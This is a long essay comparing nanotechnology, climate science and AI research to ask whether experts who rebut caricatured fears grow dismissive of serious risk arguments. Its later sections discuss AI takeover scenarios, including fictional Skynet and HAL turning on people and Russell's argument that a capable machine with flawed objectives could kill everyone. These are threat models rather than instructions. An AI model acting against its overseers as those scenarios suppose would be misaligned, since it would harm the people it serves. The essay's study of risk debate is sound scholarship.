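When nanotechnology began to attract public attention, many of its supporters treated the dispute over GM crops as a warning. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, told Congress in 2003 that GM crops had gone from "wow" to "yuck" and that people developing nanotechnology should learn from this. Kearnes and colleagues write that it seemed important in Britain to stop nanotechnology from becoming "the next GM", but they thought the comparison was weak because nanotechnology covers many different products and processes.

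Arie Rip, a philosopher of science and technology at the University of Twente, disputed the lesson in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006). "Folk theory" is Rip's term for a general belief that has some basis in experience and guides what people do, but that nobody has checked systematically. The "wow-to-yuck" story was one of these. Genetic engineering had critics from the beginning, as the early controversy over recombinant DNA shows, so there was never a period of simple public enthusiasm.

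Rip called another folk theory "nanophobia-phobia", an excessive fear of public fear. Josh's *NanoPhobia … Phobia* quotes the physicist Richard Jones, who described it as an "unreasonable and exaggerated conviction" that an ignorant public would reject a promising technology because of irresponsible media coverage. Rip thought much of the talk about public fear came from nanotechnologists and commentators on the field, and that worry about possible public worry had acquired "a life of its own".

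Rip's best example was a film that was never made. *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a post on Jones's blog Soft Machines, recounts that insiders widely feared a major backlash if Hollywood adapted *Prey*, Michael Crichton's 2002 novel about a swarm of tiny robots. Rejeski, in *Why nano fear will not disappear*, warned that such a film could easily reach 20 million people. But *Nanophobia-phobia* (2006), from the Center for Nanotechnology in Society, cites Rip's article as reporting that more of the people who read *Prey* came away interested in nanotechnology and positive about it. Rip had found something similar in 1982 among chemists, who liked chemistry more than the public did but greatly overestimated how much the public disliked it.

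People who read techno-thrillers may be unusually fond of technology, and findings about chemists in 1982 may not apply to nanotechnologists in 2003. Still, Rip's examples point to a problem with the first claim of the carry-over hypothesis, that practitioners mostly meet caricatures. Nanotechnologists had themselves imagined some of the public fears they prepared to rebut. A practitioner who expects crude fears might also mistake a careful question for a crude one, although Rip did not test this.

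Fear of alarming the public can discourage discussion of risks even among people who take the risks seriously. Physics Today's *The larger world of nano* reported second-hand that some directors of nanotechnology centres worried that studies of the field's social effects might alert the public to potential risks and provoke a backlash. TEPCO similarly worried about what new safeguards would suggest to the neighbours.

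Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (July 2003) called worries about the unknown effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment "reasonable", and said that scientists considered a plague of self-replicating robots ridiculous. It also warned researchers against glib replies, such as the remark that tiny self-replicating objects already exist and are called bacteria and viruses. The warning was a good one, because the existence of bacteria doesn't refute the idea of self-replicating machines and, if anything, shows that something of that size can copy itself.

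The editorial ended by predicting that opposition would fade if scientists could show the public that nanotechnology posed no danger to health or the environment. But the writer had just called the danger from nanoparticles an open question, so scientists might not be able to show this. The editorial assessed the serious argument fairly but also expected research to reassure people, and it is hard to tell which attitude would have prevailed if the research had found harm.

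### How grey goo became a caricature

Grey goo started out as an argument with stated premises. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines of molecular size that would build products atom by atom and could also build copies of themselves. He pointed out how fast their numbers could grow. If one machine takes 1,000 seconds to make a copy, and every copy does the same, then the number of machines after *t* seconds is

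*N*(*t*) = 2^(*t*/1000)

A machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and whose copies do the same, would become about 69 billion machines after 36 doublings, or ten hours. Drexler calculated that the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of material first. The danger therefore depends on whether such machines can exist, whether they can feed on ordinary matter outside a factory, and whether anyone would build one that could.

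In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that he had described the grey goo worst case because he feared people would be too taken with the benefits of nanotechnology to think about its risks. He had not expected swarms of "nanobugs" to dominate the popular view of the subject, and he regretted choosing such a catchy name.

The idea reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a prominent technologist who had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired. Joy was still making a serious argument. He said that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines were more dangerous than earlier weapons because they might copy themselves, and he urged scientists to give up some lines of research.

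Laurent and Petit (2005), in *Nanosciences and its Convergence with other Technologies*, identify three events that made a mostly private debate public. The first was the publication of the novel *Prey* in November 2002. In *Let Us Prey*, the historian McCray (2013) suspects, partly from his own father's example, that many Americans first learned about nanotechnology from the novel. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, called for a moratorium on products made with nanotechnology. In April Prince Charles asked British scientists to consider nanotechnology's environmental and social risks, and the press connected his concern with grey goo. He later complained that the media had greatly exaggerated his position.

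In its report, the ETC Group mentioned grey goo as a long-term risk, but it also argued that nanoparticles might build up in the body, enter the food chain and turn out to be toxic, as asbestos had. There was some evidence for this concern. Laurent and Petit cite experiments in which carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, damaged the lungs of rats and mice, apparently because the lungs could not break them down. They also observe that writers seldom presented grey goo as a real danger, and more often used it to catch readers' attention before moving on to subjects such as toxicity. So a nanotechnologist who read beyond the headlines in 2003 would often have found a serious argument in the same document as the caricature.

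### Smalley's chemistry and Smalley's complaint

The best-known scientific critic of Drexler's machines was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In Scientific American in September 2001, he raised two objections to a robot that would build things atom by atom. The first, which he called "fat fingers", was that a chemical reaction involves several neighbouring atoms at once, and the robot would need a separate arm to control each of them. The arms would themselves be made of atoms, so they would not all fit into the space. The second, "sticky fingers", was that an atom would often bond to the arm holding it, so the robot could not release it in the right place.

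Drexler replied that his assemblers would not have such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, which carry out reactions and build proteins in living cells, do precise chemistry without picking up single atoms, and he thought artificial machines could too. The two men continued the argument in letters that Chemical & Engineering News published in December 2003.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he objected that such enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water could make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his proposed machines would use no liquid. They would hold reactive molecules and bring them together in exactly the right position. Smalley did not believe that pushing two molecules together would make them react as intended. He thought a machine would need something as complicated as an enzyme to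 guide the reaction, which brought back the problem of water. They never agreed on this point.

All of these objections concern whether the machines can exist. Smalley also made a separate complaint about fear. In his final letter, he described speaking to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston and reading some of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half of those essays assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. Smalley accused Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children". This might be a good reason to speak more carefully in schools, but it doesn't affect whether the machines are chemically possible.

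The dates make it less likely that Smalley's annoyance at the scare produced his objections. He published the first two more than a year before *Prey* and the publicity of 2003, although Joy's essay had already appeared. He also wrote in the exchange that Drexler's book had got him started in nanotechnology, so he had not begun with contempt for the idea. His interests offer another possible explanation. He had campaigned for government funding of nanotechnology and had helped found a company that made carbon nanotubes, and a public scare could have harmed both.

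Smalley seems more open to criticism for the breadth of his conclusion. He had argued against one design, a robot with atom-sized fingers, but concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were impossible in general. Drexler complained that the fingers were a straw man. By 2003 Smalley was answering something closer to Drexler's actual proposal, and his objections about water and the control of reactions are harder to dismiss, but they don't prove that such nanobots are impossible. Laurent and Petit wrote in 2005 that there was no scientifically grounded answer to whether anyone would one day build nanorobots from scratch.

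Drexler himself blamed something very close to carry-over, writing in 2004 that other researchers' efforts to dissociate their fields from grey goo had led to "false scientific denials of the original concepts". On his account, nanotechnologists rejected molecular manufacturing, the use of machines to build products with atomic precision, because they wanted to be rid of the caricature. But he was defending his life's work, and the denials were false only if that work was sound, which Smalley disputed. Researchers could also have issued such denials to protect their funding, without becoming any worse at judging the idea.

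Drexler's behaviour is evidence against the hypothesis. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need machines that copy themselves. A factory the size of a desktop printer, with tiny parts fixed in place, would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require. Drexler now called grey goo "an obsolete distraction", but admitted that no physical law ruled it out.

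The paper rejected one premise of the 1986 scenario, that someone would have a reason to build such a machine, and it dealt better with accidents than with deliberate harm. But Drexler did not dismiss danger in general. In the same article, he warned about what people might do with molecular manufacturing amid economic and strategic competition. The press had difficulty reporting both views. By his account, the Sydney Morning Herald reported him as saying that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology, and two sentences later as warning of powerful new weapons.

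A month after Drexler and Phoenix's paper, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published the report that the British government had commissioned after Prince Charles's intervention. It put grey goo in an annex and found no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. It treated nanoparticles as a much more serious risk, and recommended that factories and laboratories handle manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes as if they were hazardous until more was known. It also called for public debate before "deeply entrenched or polarised positions" appeared (quoted by Kearnes and colleagues). The panel's scientists knew the caricature well, and rejecting it did not stop them from recommending precautions against a different risk. They discussed Drexler's molecular manufacturing only briefly, perhaps either because it was close to grey goo or because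 it lacked published evidence.

### More worried than the public

A survey three years later found a similar pattern among working scientists, which matters because a panel of two academies may have been unusually careful. In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) put identically worded questions to 1,015 American adults by telephone and 363 American nanotechnology scientists and engineers by post. The scientists came from a list of about 1,000 whose recent work in the field other researchers had cited at least five times. About 31% of the people approached by telephone took part, and about 40% of the scientists.

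The scientists were more optimistic than the public about the benefits of nanotechnology and less worried about five of the seven risks in the survey, but they were more worried about the other two, harm to human health and new forms of pollution. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanotechnology Survey* (2007), more than 30% of scientists were concerned about health, compared with 20% of the public, and 20% were concerned about pollution, compared with 15% of the public. The difference over health is much too large to be an accident of sampling. The difference over pollution is less certain, since two equally worried groups would show a gap that large in roughly one survey out of 30.

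Self-replicating robots were the risk that worried the fewest people. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Public and Researchers Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009) reports that about one in ten members of the public and about one in twenty researchers considered them a risk. Five years after *Prey*, twice as many Americans were worried about their health as about these robots. This supports Rip, since a scientist who assumed that grey goo dominated public concern would have been badly wrong.

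The survey is also the best evidence in this case against the idea that rebutting grey goo made nanoscientists dismissive of danger in general. If it had, they would probably have been less worried than the public about all seven risks, but they were not less worried about health or pollution, the risks with the most laboratory evidence behind them. Experts had usually been less worried than the public in earlier disputes over nuclear energy and GM food, and a small Swiss study of 375 lay people and 46 experts had suggested the same was true of nanotechnology.

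Scheufele and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the first claim of the hypothesis. Scientists and officials had spent several years discussing the lack of research on nanoparticle safety, and interest groups had pressed regulators to act, but little of this reached the public through the media. Nanoscientists had therefore met the serious argument in their own journals and meetings. The caricature may have affected them in other ways, but it had not prevented them from taking in evidence that arrived through professional channels.

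The survey did not record which scientists had answered questions about grey goo, so it cannot compare those who had rebutted it with those who had not. It compared scientists with a public that had heard little about nanoparticles, and scientists could be more worried than that public and still discount the risk. Nearly 70% of the scientists did not express concern about health, and some of them might have done so if they had never had to deal with *Prey*.

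Carry-over could still occur in a narrower form, with practitioners discounting only arguments that resemble the caricature. The low figure for self-replicating robots fits this, as does the hostility towards molecular manufacturing that Drexler described. But scientists who understood the chemistry and agreed with Smalley would have given the same answers. The narrower form also doesn't easily explain why scientists worried less than the public about the other four risks: loss of privacy, loss of jobs, use by terrorists and an arms race. None of these looks much like grey goo, and the last is close to what Drexler considered the real danger. A simpler explanation is that nanoscientists worried most about the harms their own field had the tools to measure. A chemist can judge the quality of a study of nanotubes in the lungs of mice, but has no special training for judging whether a new material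 will start an arms race.

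## Climate science: critics' framing in scientists' own work

Nanoscientists who rebutted grey goo were arguing against an exaggerated danger. Climate scientists mostly have to rebut claims that understate one, such as the claim that global warming has stopped. By analogy with the carry-over hypothesis, years of refuting bad arguments for calm should make them too quick to dismiss good ones, and the inoculation experiments also suggest this. But a group led by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and the historian Naomi Oreskes has argued that climate scientists drifted towards the critics they were refuting. If so, rebutting a bad argument can alter experts' judgment, but not in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

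### How a false claim might affect the people refuting it

In *Seepage*, Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues (2015) argued that outspoken public opposition may lead scientists to take positions they would otherwise be less likely to take. They thought this could happen even to scientists who recognise the opponents' arguments as false and are actively rebutting them. In a summary of the paper for Shaping Tomorrow's World, also titled *Seepage*, Lewandowsky gives two criteria for detecting seepage. Scientists must have adopted language or assumptions from outside their community or from a few dissenters within it, and this must depart from earlier scientific practice without a good reason. Seepage ranges in severity from changes in wording alone to changes in how scientists interpret their data.

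The paper borrows three mechanisms from psychology, which can be illustrated by a reporter asking a climate scientist whether warming stopped in 1998 and whether the field has been exaggerating.

Stereotype threat is the way people react when something reminds them of an unflattering stereotype about their group. A reporter who asks whether warming has stopped may remind a climate scientist that critics call climate scientists alarmists. The scientist may correctly answer that warming continues, but then dwell on the uncertainties and leave out the worst plausible outcomes. In *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*, Lewandowsky quotes Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, as suspecting that attacks on his public statements have a similar effect on him, making him "water down what I say".

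Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people in a group hold a view but wrongly think that most of the others do not. A scientist who considers a decade of slow warming unremarkable might assume from the amount of coverage that their colleagues are puzzled by it, and so keep quiet at the next meeting. Each silence then makes the mistake more convincing to everyone else. Among the public, Geiger and Swim (2016) report in *Climate of silence* that people concerned about climate change say less about it when they misjudge what others think. Geiger et al. (2025) found that people in 11 countries underestimated how common such concern was, but that telling them the true figure had little effect. Scientists read each other's papers, so they should misjudge each other's views less than the public does.

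The third-person effect is people's tendency to think that persuasive messages influence others more than themselves, and to underestimate the influence on themselves. For example, a scientist worries that critics' false claim will mislead a reporter's readers, but doesn't notice that he has started to use the critics' words. The effect can explain why an expert would overlook a claim's influence, but not why a claim the expert knows is false would have any influence.

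### The "pause" in global warming

In 2006 Bob Carter, an Australian geologist, wrote in The Telegraph that global warming "stopped in 1998". That year had been unusually hot, so trends starting there looked flatter. *The "pause" in global warming* (Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes, 2016) describes how the idea spread from opinion pages to scientific journals. By 2014 scientists had published more than 40 papers on the "pause" or "hiatus", and Nature journals had devoted two special issues to it. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, used "the recent pause in global warming" in the title of a 2013 report.

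The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also adopted "hiatus" in its 2013 report. It used the word to mean that the warming trend was lower in 1998–2012 than in 1951–2012. The German government had objected to the word in a draft as "strongly misleading", saying that warming had slowed but not paused.

The research confirmed that greenhouse gases were still warming the planet. But several papers began by presenting rising carbon dioxide and nearly flat temperatures as a contradiction. One said the lack of warming was "challenging the prevailing view that anthropogenic forcing causes climate warming". Climate scientists had known for decades that natural variation can hide the long-term trend for ten years or more. As Lewandowsky pointed out in Inside Climate News' *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science*,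 even scientists who denied that warming had paused used their critics' word for it.

The temperature record doesn't support Carter. Between 1970 and 2014 the world warmed by about 0.17°C per decade. Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes calculated the trend for each of the 31 fifteen-year periods in that span, using four datasets, and every trend was above zero. But the rate depended heavily on the choice of period. It was 0.31°C per decade for the fifteen years centred on 1999 and 0.11°C for those centred on 2005. The fast period differed from the long-term rate by 0.14°C per decade, more than twice the slow period's difference of 0.06°C.

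They also showed 25 economists the temperature data up to 2010, labelled "world agricultural output", along with a version of Carter's claim that growth had stopped in 1998. Of the economists, 68% agreed that the data contradicted the claim and 76% that it was misleading. This is good evidence against Carter's claim, but the economists did not judge the weaker claim that growth had slowed, which many of the climate papers were about.

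The seepage argument depends mainly on a difference in the attention scientists gave to fast and slow warming. The period of fast warming deviated more from the trend than the slowdown did, but it prompted no similar wave of papers. According to Pacific Standard's *Climate Change Denial Is Also Impacting Scientists Themselves*, Lewandowsky and his colleagues said this was because no significant group of critics misrepresents climate science by exaggerating it.

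### Scientists who thought the slowdown was worth studying

Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues (2016), in *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown*, replied that the slowdown was real and had taught scientists a good deal. They agreed that warming had not stopped and that words like "pause" had been unfortunate. They disagreed mainly about what to compare the slow years with. From the 1950s to the 1970s temperatures barely rose, because sulphate pollution reflected sunlight and offset a greenhouse effect weaker than today's. A 1950–1999 baseline includes those flat decades, which makes the years after 2000 look normal. Fyfe and colleagues preferred 1972–2001, when human influence on the climate grew fairly steadily, and found that warming in 2001–2014 was significantly slower.

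This choice is reasonable, but it probably exaggerates the slowdown relative to the human-caused trend. They themselves say that natural variation added to the warming in 1972–2001 and reduced it afterwards.

They also pointed out that the world had warmed considerably less than climate models had simulated on average. Perhaps the climate was less sensitive to greenhouse gases than scientists thought, something was cooling it more than expected, or the oceans were temporarily taking up more heat. Much of the gap turned out to come from the Pacific, where stronger trade winds had cooled the surface. In 10 of 262 simulations, the Pacific happened to go through the same phase as the real ocean at the same time, and those ten reproduced the slow warming.

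On this account, scientists studied the slowdown because of a mismatch in their data. Fyfe and colleagues date serious interest in it to about 2009, three years after Carter's article, and trace the underlying research to the 1990s. But they also write that intense political and public scrutiny had made a timely explanation "imperative". So outside attention affected what scientists worked on, which is a weaker effect than changing what they believed.

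Richard Betts of the Met Office disputed the claim that scientists had paid less attention to fast warming than to slow warming. He said that scientists had studied short-term variation in the 1990s, and that the rapid warming after 1992 needed no special explanation because the planet was recovering from the cooling caused by Mount Pinatubo's eruption. HotWhopper's *Seeps and scams part III* (2015) objected that Betts had ignored the claim's context, which compared how scientists responded to fast and slow warming. Lewandowsky answered that the fast period had lasted 15 years, too long for the eruption to account for all of it. The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf added that he and his colleagues had noted the fast warming in a 2007 paper and named natural variability as the first likely reason. Scientists had therefore noticed the fast warming but found it much less puzzling than the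 slow warming.

Scientists may have had a good reason to study the slow warming more closely than the fast warming, because it was the larger surprise. The fast warming was in the upper part of the range that the IPCC had projected, but the slow warming was nearly outside the range of the models. In 1998–2012, 111 of 114 simulations warmed more than the real world did. Scientists would probably have focused on the slow warming even if nobody had ever denied climate change.

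*The 'pause' in global warming in historical context* (Lewandowsky, Cowtan and colleagues, 2018) reconstructed the data and model projections that scientists had at the time. The usual statistical test gave apparent evidence of a mismatch between models and observations, but only from 2011 to 2013. Of the 50 papers it examined on the mismatch, 31 studied a period ending in one of those years. Later corrections to both the observations and the models removed the mismatch.

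Lewandowsky and colleagues also thought the usual test was wrong, because researchers had chosen to study the period for its slow warming. To see how much this mattered, they simulated temperature histories in which nothing unusual happened and picked the slowest 15 years from one of them. The test should wrongly classify a randomly chosen period as abnormally slow about 5% of the time, but it did so nearly half the time when they picked the slowest period.

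This is closer to seepage in the serious sense than the choice of words is. By my count, 20 of the 50 papers started their period in 1998, as Carter did. Anyone who adopted that starting point without correcting for it also adopted a statistical error. But researchers in many fields make the same error, testing a pattern on the data that suggested it, without any pressure from critics.

The two sides were closer than their papers' titles suggest. Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes commented on drafts of the reply by Fyfe and colleagues, and the climate scientist Michael Mann co-wrote both that reply and the 2018 paper. Betts still objected to the accusation against his field. In a comment for the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to research claiming 'pause' in global temperature increase never existed* (2018), he said scientists should be free to investigate an interesting phenomenon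 when they see one.

### Did anyone's beliefs change?

The seepage paper relies on one example and on psychological research from other settings. It did not measure what climate scientists believed, or compare those who often answered critics with those who never did. When Betts asked for evidence that scientists really saw a decade of slower warming as a challenge to greenhouse theory, Lewandowsky quoted papers that framed it that way, "even if they don't actually believe that". He thereby conceded that the framing may not reflect what scientists believed, which is what matters most for the carry-over hypothesis.

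In *Influence and seepage*, Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that the evidence in the 2015 paper was only circumstantial. They built a computer model in which simulated scientists examined real temperature data and exchanged conclusions. Adding a minority who interpreted very short trends with a bias delayed, but did not prevent, agreement that the climate was changing. The simulated scientists treated what this minority told them as evidence. The result therefore applies to real scientists only if they do the same, which is doubtful when they know a claim is false and are rebutting it.

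The clearest candidate for a change of belief is a 2013 paper in which Otto and colleagues interpreted the slow warming as a sign that the climate might be less sensitive to greenhouse gases than previously thought. Lewis (2013), in *Nic Lewis on the UK Met Office on the pause*, points out that 14 of its authors were lead or coordinating lead authors of the forthcoming IPCC report. This could be called seepage, but it also looks like experts fairly considering a serious argument whose conclusion their critics would welcome. Leading climate scientists would be unlikely to have written this paper if answering deniers had made them dismiss everything that resembled denial, though nobody has recorded how often its authors had answered deniers.

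### Erring on the side of least drama

Two years before the seepage paper, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists lean towards cautious estimates, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". They collected earlier studies that compared projections, mostly the IPCC's, with what happened.

| Quantity | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
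| Sea level | Rise of less than 2 mm a year (2001 report) | 3.3 mm a year in 1993–2006 |
| Surface temperature | A range of warming rates (2001 report) | 0.33°C in 16 years, in the upper part of the range |
| Summer sea ice in the Arctic | Model simulations (2007 report) | Faster loss than in any of the models |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | Scenarios developed in 1999 | Close to the highest scenarios until the financial crisis |

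Brysse and colleagues' case that climate scientists are too cautious rests mostly on sea level and sea ice. Emissions provide little evidence of scientists' caution, because they depend on economic growth and energy use. The temperature comparison covers 1990–2006, almost the same years as the fast warming that the seepage paper treats as a passing fluctuation. Over the next few years the models appeared to project too much warming, but the 2018 analysis found no reliable difference between models and observations once scientists had corrected the data. Brysse and colleagues also acknowledge that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming than followed. Later evaluations therefore don't show that temperature projections were consistently too low or too high.

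The IPCC's 2007 projection of sea level rise shows how caution can lower an estimate. While preparing the report, IPCC authors learned that parts of the Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than their models had simulated. They could not calculate how the flow of ice would speed up, so they left out any acceleration and projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100, with a caveat. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres. Several of the IPCC authors said in interviews that they had made the best judgment possible at the time. That may be true, but a reader who took only the numbers from the report would have missed the possible acceleration, which was the most alarming part of the problem.

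The main explanation Brysse and colleagues give, besides fear of seeming alarmist, is that scientists value restraint and demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one. They point to the 1980s debate over whether a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs. Many palaeontologists resisted the idea, although no industry or political movement was pressing them to reject it. One palaeontologist, Dale Russell, wrote that a colleague faced with a catastrophic explanation would probably prefer one that satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment".

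Interviews and the history of ozone research provide more direct evidence of fear. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. An unexpectedly warm late winter prevented it, and conservative newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought that industry's attacks on the climate scientist Ben Santer after the 1995 report had made later authors more cautious.

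Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, went further and said that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than those in the IPCC's report. If he was right, those scientists published something milder than they believed, rather than misjudging the danger. Some of TEPCO's staff were similarly unable to admit what they thought because of the company's safety myth.

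### When the caricature is alarmist

Climate scientists faced critics who said the danger was small, and they also worked in a profession that distrusts drama. A scientist who understates the danger may therefore be moving towards the critics' view or avoiding drama. These two influences would have opposite effects on AI researchers answering questions about killer robots. Moving towards the views they were rebutting would make them more worried about AI, while avoiding drama would make them less worried.

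Stereotype threat could easily apply to AI researchers. A researcher who has just told a reporter that Skynet is nonsense may not want to add that advanced AI could kill everyone for other reasons, because the two claims sound alike. This reluctance would first affect what the researcher says, and the climate evidence doesn't establish that it later affects what they think.

Pluralistic ignorance could also apply. Researchers who privately worry about AI might hear colleagues mock the film and conclude that the rest of the field finds the worry silly. If so, a confidential survey would show more concern than the field's public statements suggest.

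The third-person effect fits less well, because it would make researchers more receptive to the film's message without their noticing. They might still absorb the film's framing while rejecting its message, as climate scientists absorbed their critics' framing when they explained why the "pause" was not a problem for greenhouse theory. A researcher who is often asked whether machines will become conscious and turn on people could come to think that AI risk is a question about consciousness and malice. Russell's argument about flawed objectives would then seem irrelevant, because it involves neither. This kind of carry-over is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happens.

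Scientists can prefer undramatic conclusions even when no one has caricatured the risk. Human extinction is about as dramatic as a conclusion can be, so a scientist with this preference would demand unusually strong evidence for it even if they had never spoken to a reporter. Comparing researchers who often answer the public with similar colleagues who never do would help separate this preference from carry-over, since the preference should be about equally strong in both groups.

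## AI researchers' public answers to the Terminator story

Several prominent AI researchers have answered popular fears about their field in print, some of them many times. Their answers show which argument each researcher was rebutting, and sometimes what happened when a colleague raised the serious argument directly, but they don't reveal everything the researchers believed.

### Futurists, novelists and the AAAI panel

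In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society for AI researchers, set up a panel of leading figures to consider the field's long-term future. AAAI promised in the terms of reference a report on "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". The panel met at Asilomar in February 2009, partly to echo the biologists' 1975 meeting there. The biologists had faced an urgent decision, but many AI researchers were disappointed by their field's slow progress.

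Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the panel, summarised its discussions in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). One of the panel's three groups considered concerns that came from lay people and had been popularised by science fiction. Its members also reviewed earlier writing on an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design more intelligent computers, which then do the same. Overall, the panelists doubted that this would happen or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale.

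Horvitz and Selman gave no argument for these doubts. They described the opposing views as those of "futurists and science-fiction authors", and they did not mention instrumental convergence, although Steve Omohundro had published a paper on it in 2008. They reported a suggestion that researchers tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists". The panel was therefore planning to reassure people before it had published its reasons. But the panelists also wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted technical work on how likely an intelligence explosion was, so the panel probably did not consider the whole subject science fiction.

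In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the warnings had come "from outside AI" and that panelists had found them too alarmist. This supports the claim that practitioners mostly heard from outsiders, but not the claim that the outsiders' arguments were all crude. About five years after the panel, Selman saw a change of mood among a good fraction of AI researchers, which he attributed mainly to technical progress, as machines were finally starting to see and hear. Better computer vision wouldn't make researchers less contemptuous of people who worry, so his explanation suggests that many of the doubters had simply thought the danger was far away.

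### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng sat on the 2009 panel, as AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* records. He made his comparison with overpopulation on Mars in a February 2015 interview, while working on AI at the Chinese search company Baidu. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, when the interviewer brought up warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking that AI might wipe out the human race, Ng replied that he saw no path "for the software we write to turn evil", and that most of the people he talked to didn't think they were on the way to sentience or consciousness.

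Ng then argued that human-level AI would need significantly different ideas, because machine translation systems had read more text than any person could in a lifetime and still translated far worse than people. He said evil AI might arrive in hundreds or thousands of years, and he didn't know how to work productively on something so distant. Unlike his remarks about evil and sentience, this point is relevant to Russell's argument, which requires a machine to be very capable but not evil or sentient.

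Ng's answer combined a forecast about AI progress with a point about sentience, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered to him. If AI improved much faster than expected, a researcher who had accepted only the forecast would start to worry, but one who had accepted the point about sentience might not, since a machine can become very capable without anyone thinking it conscious.

The comparison became a stock reply. In March 2016 Ng told a conference that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). A year later he made the same comparison about "evil AI killer robots", and added that hype about evil AI was being used to cover up the more serious problem of lost jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). His wording had become more like a film plot, and he had begun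 to suspect the motives behind the worry. Both changes fit the second claim of the carry-over hypothesis, that rebuttal changes the person who does it. But he was talking to general and business audiences, and none of these reports shows him answering a careful version of the argument.

### A report on 2030 and a poll about dates

Horvitz explained in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the 2009 panel also led to the study of that name, known as AI100. The study's first report was *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). Five of its 17 authors, including Oren Etzioni, had taken part in the 2009 panel.

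The report's sentence about superhuman robots, which Russell objected to, was one of its answers to popular fears. A presentation on AI100 (2016) quotes another, which contrasts the panel's view with "the more fantastic predictions for AI in the popular press" and finds "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Russell agreed with that finding, according to a news story that gotcha! reposted. He could agree because the finding only rules out an "imminent" threat, and his argument doesn't say when the danger will arrive. This answer to the newspapers was accurate and didn't dispute the serious argument. Only the sentence suggesting that superhuman robots were probably impossible went further than a rebuttal of the press required.

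Etzioni's poll of the same year has the same gap between question and conclusion. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 AAAI fellows replied, 41% of those he asked. None expected superintelligence within ten years, and a quarter chose "never". Etzioni's article had a subtitle stating that few experts "believe AI is a threat to humanity", but he had not asked them about threats.

Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had made an impact because it explained why a superintelligent machine might do great harm, and that Etzioni had not addressed this explanation. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Etzioni had also objected that gloomy predictions ignore the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors. Dafoe and Russell compared this objection to telling nuclear engineers who study meltdowns that they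 are ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity.

Etzioni's article quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni apologised for this in his response of 2 November 2016. He also said that he and his critics agreed that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work, which he called "a topic of major concern". He did not address the argument about objectives, except to say that he and his critics differed on many details.

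This looks more like carry-over than anything Ng said, because Etzioni was annoyed by press coverage and directed some of the annoyance at the person making the serious argument. Yet he withdrew the insult as soon as colleagues objected, and he later disputed the argument as a forecast, naming evidence that would change his mind. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises a 2020 article in which he listed signs that would show advanced AI was coming, such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. According to the post, he thought it would be too late by the time a machine passed the Turing test, in which it has to hold a conversation like a person.

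### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

The fullest rebuttal was *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, published in Scientific American in September 2019. It begins with Skynet and HAL, the computer that turns against a spaceship's crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Zador and LeCun argue that people fear a takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate.

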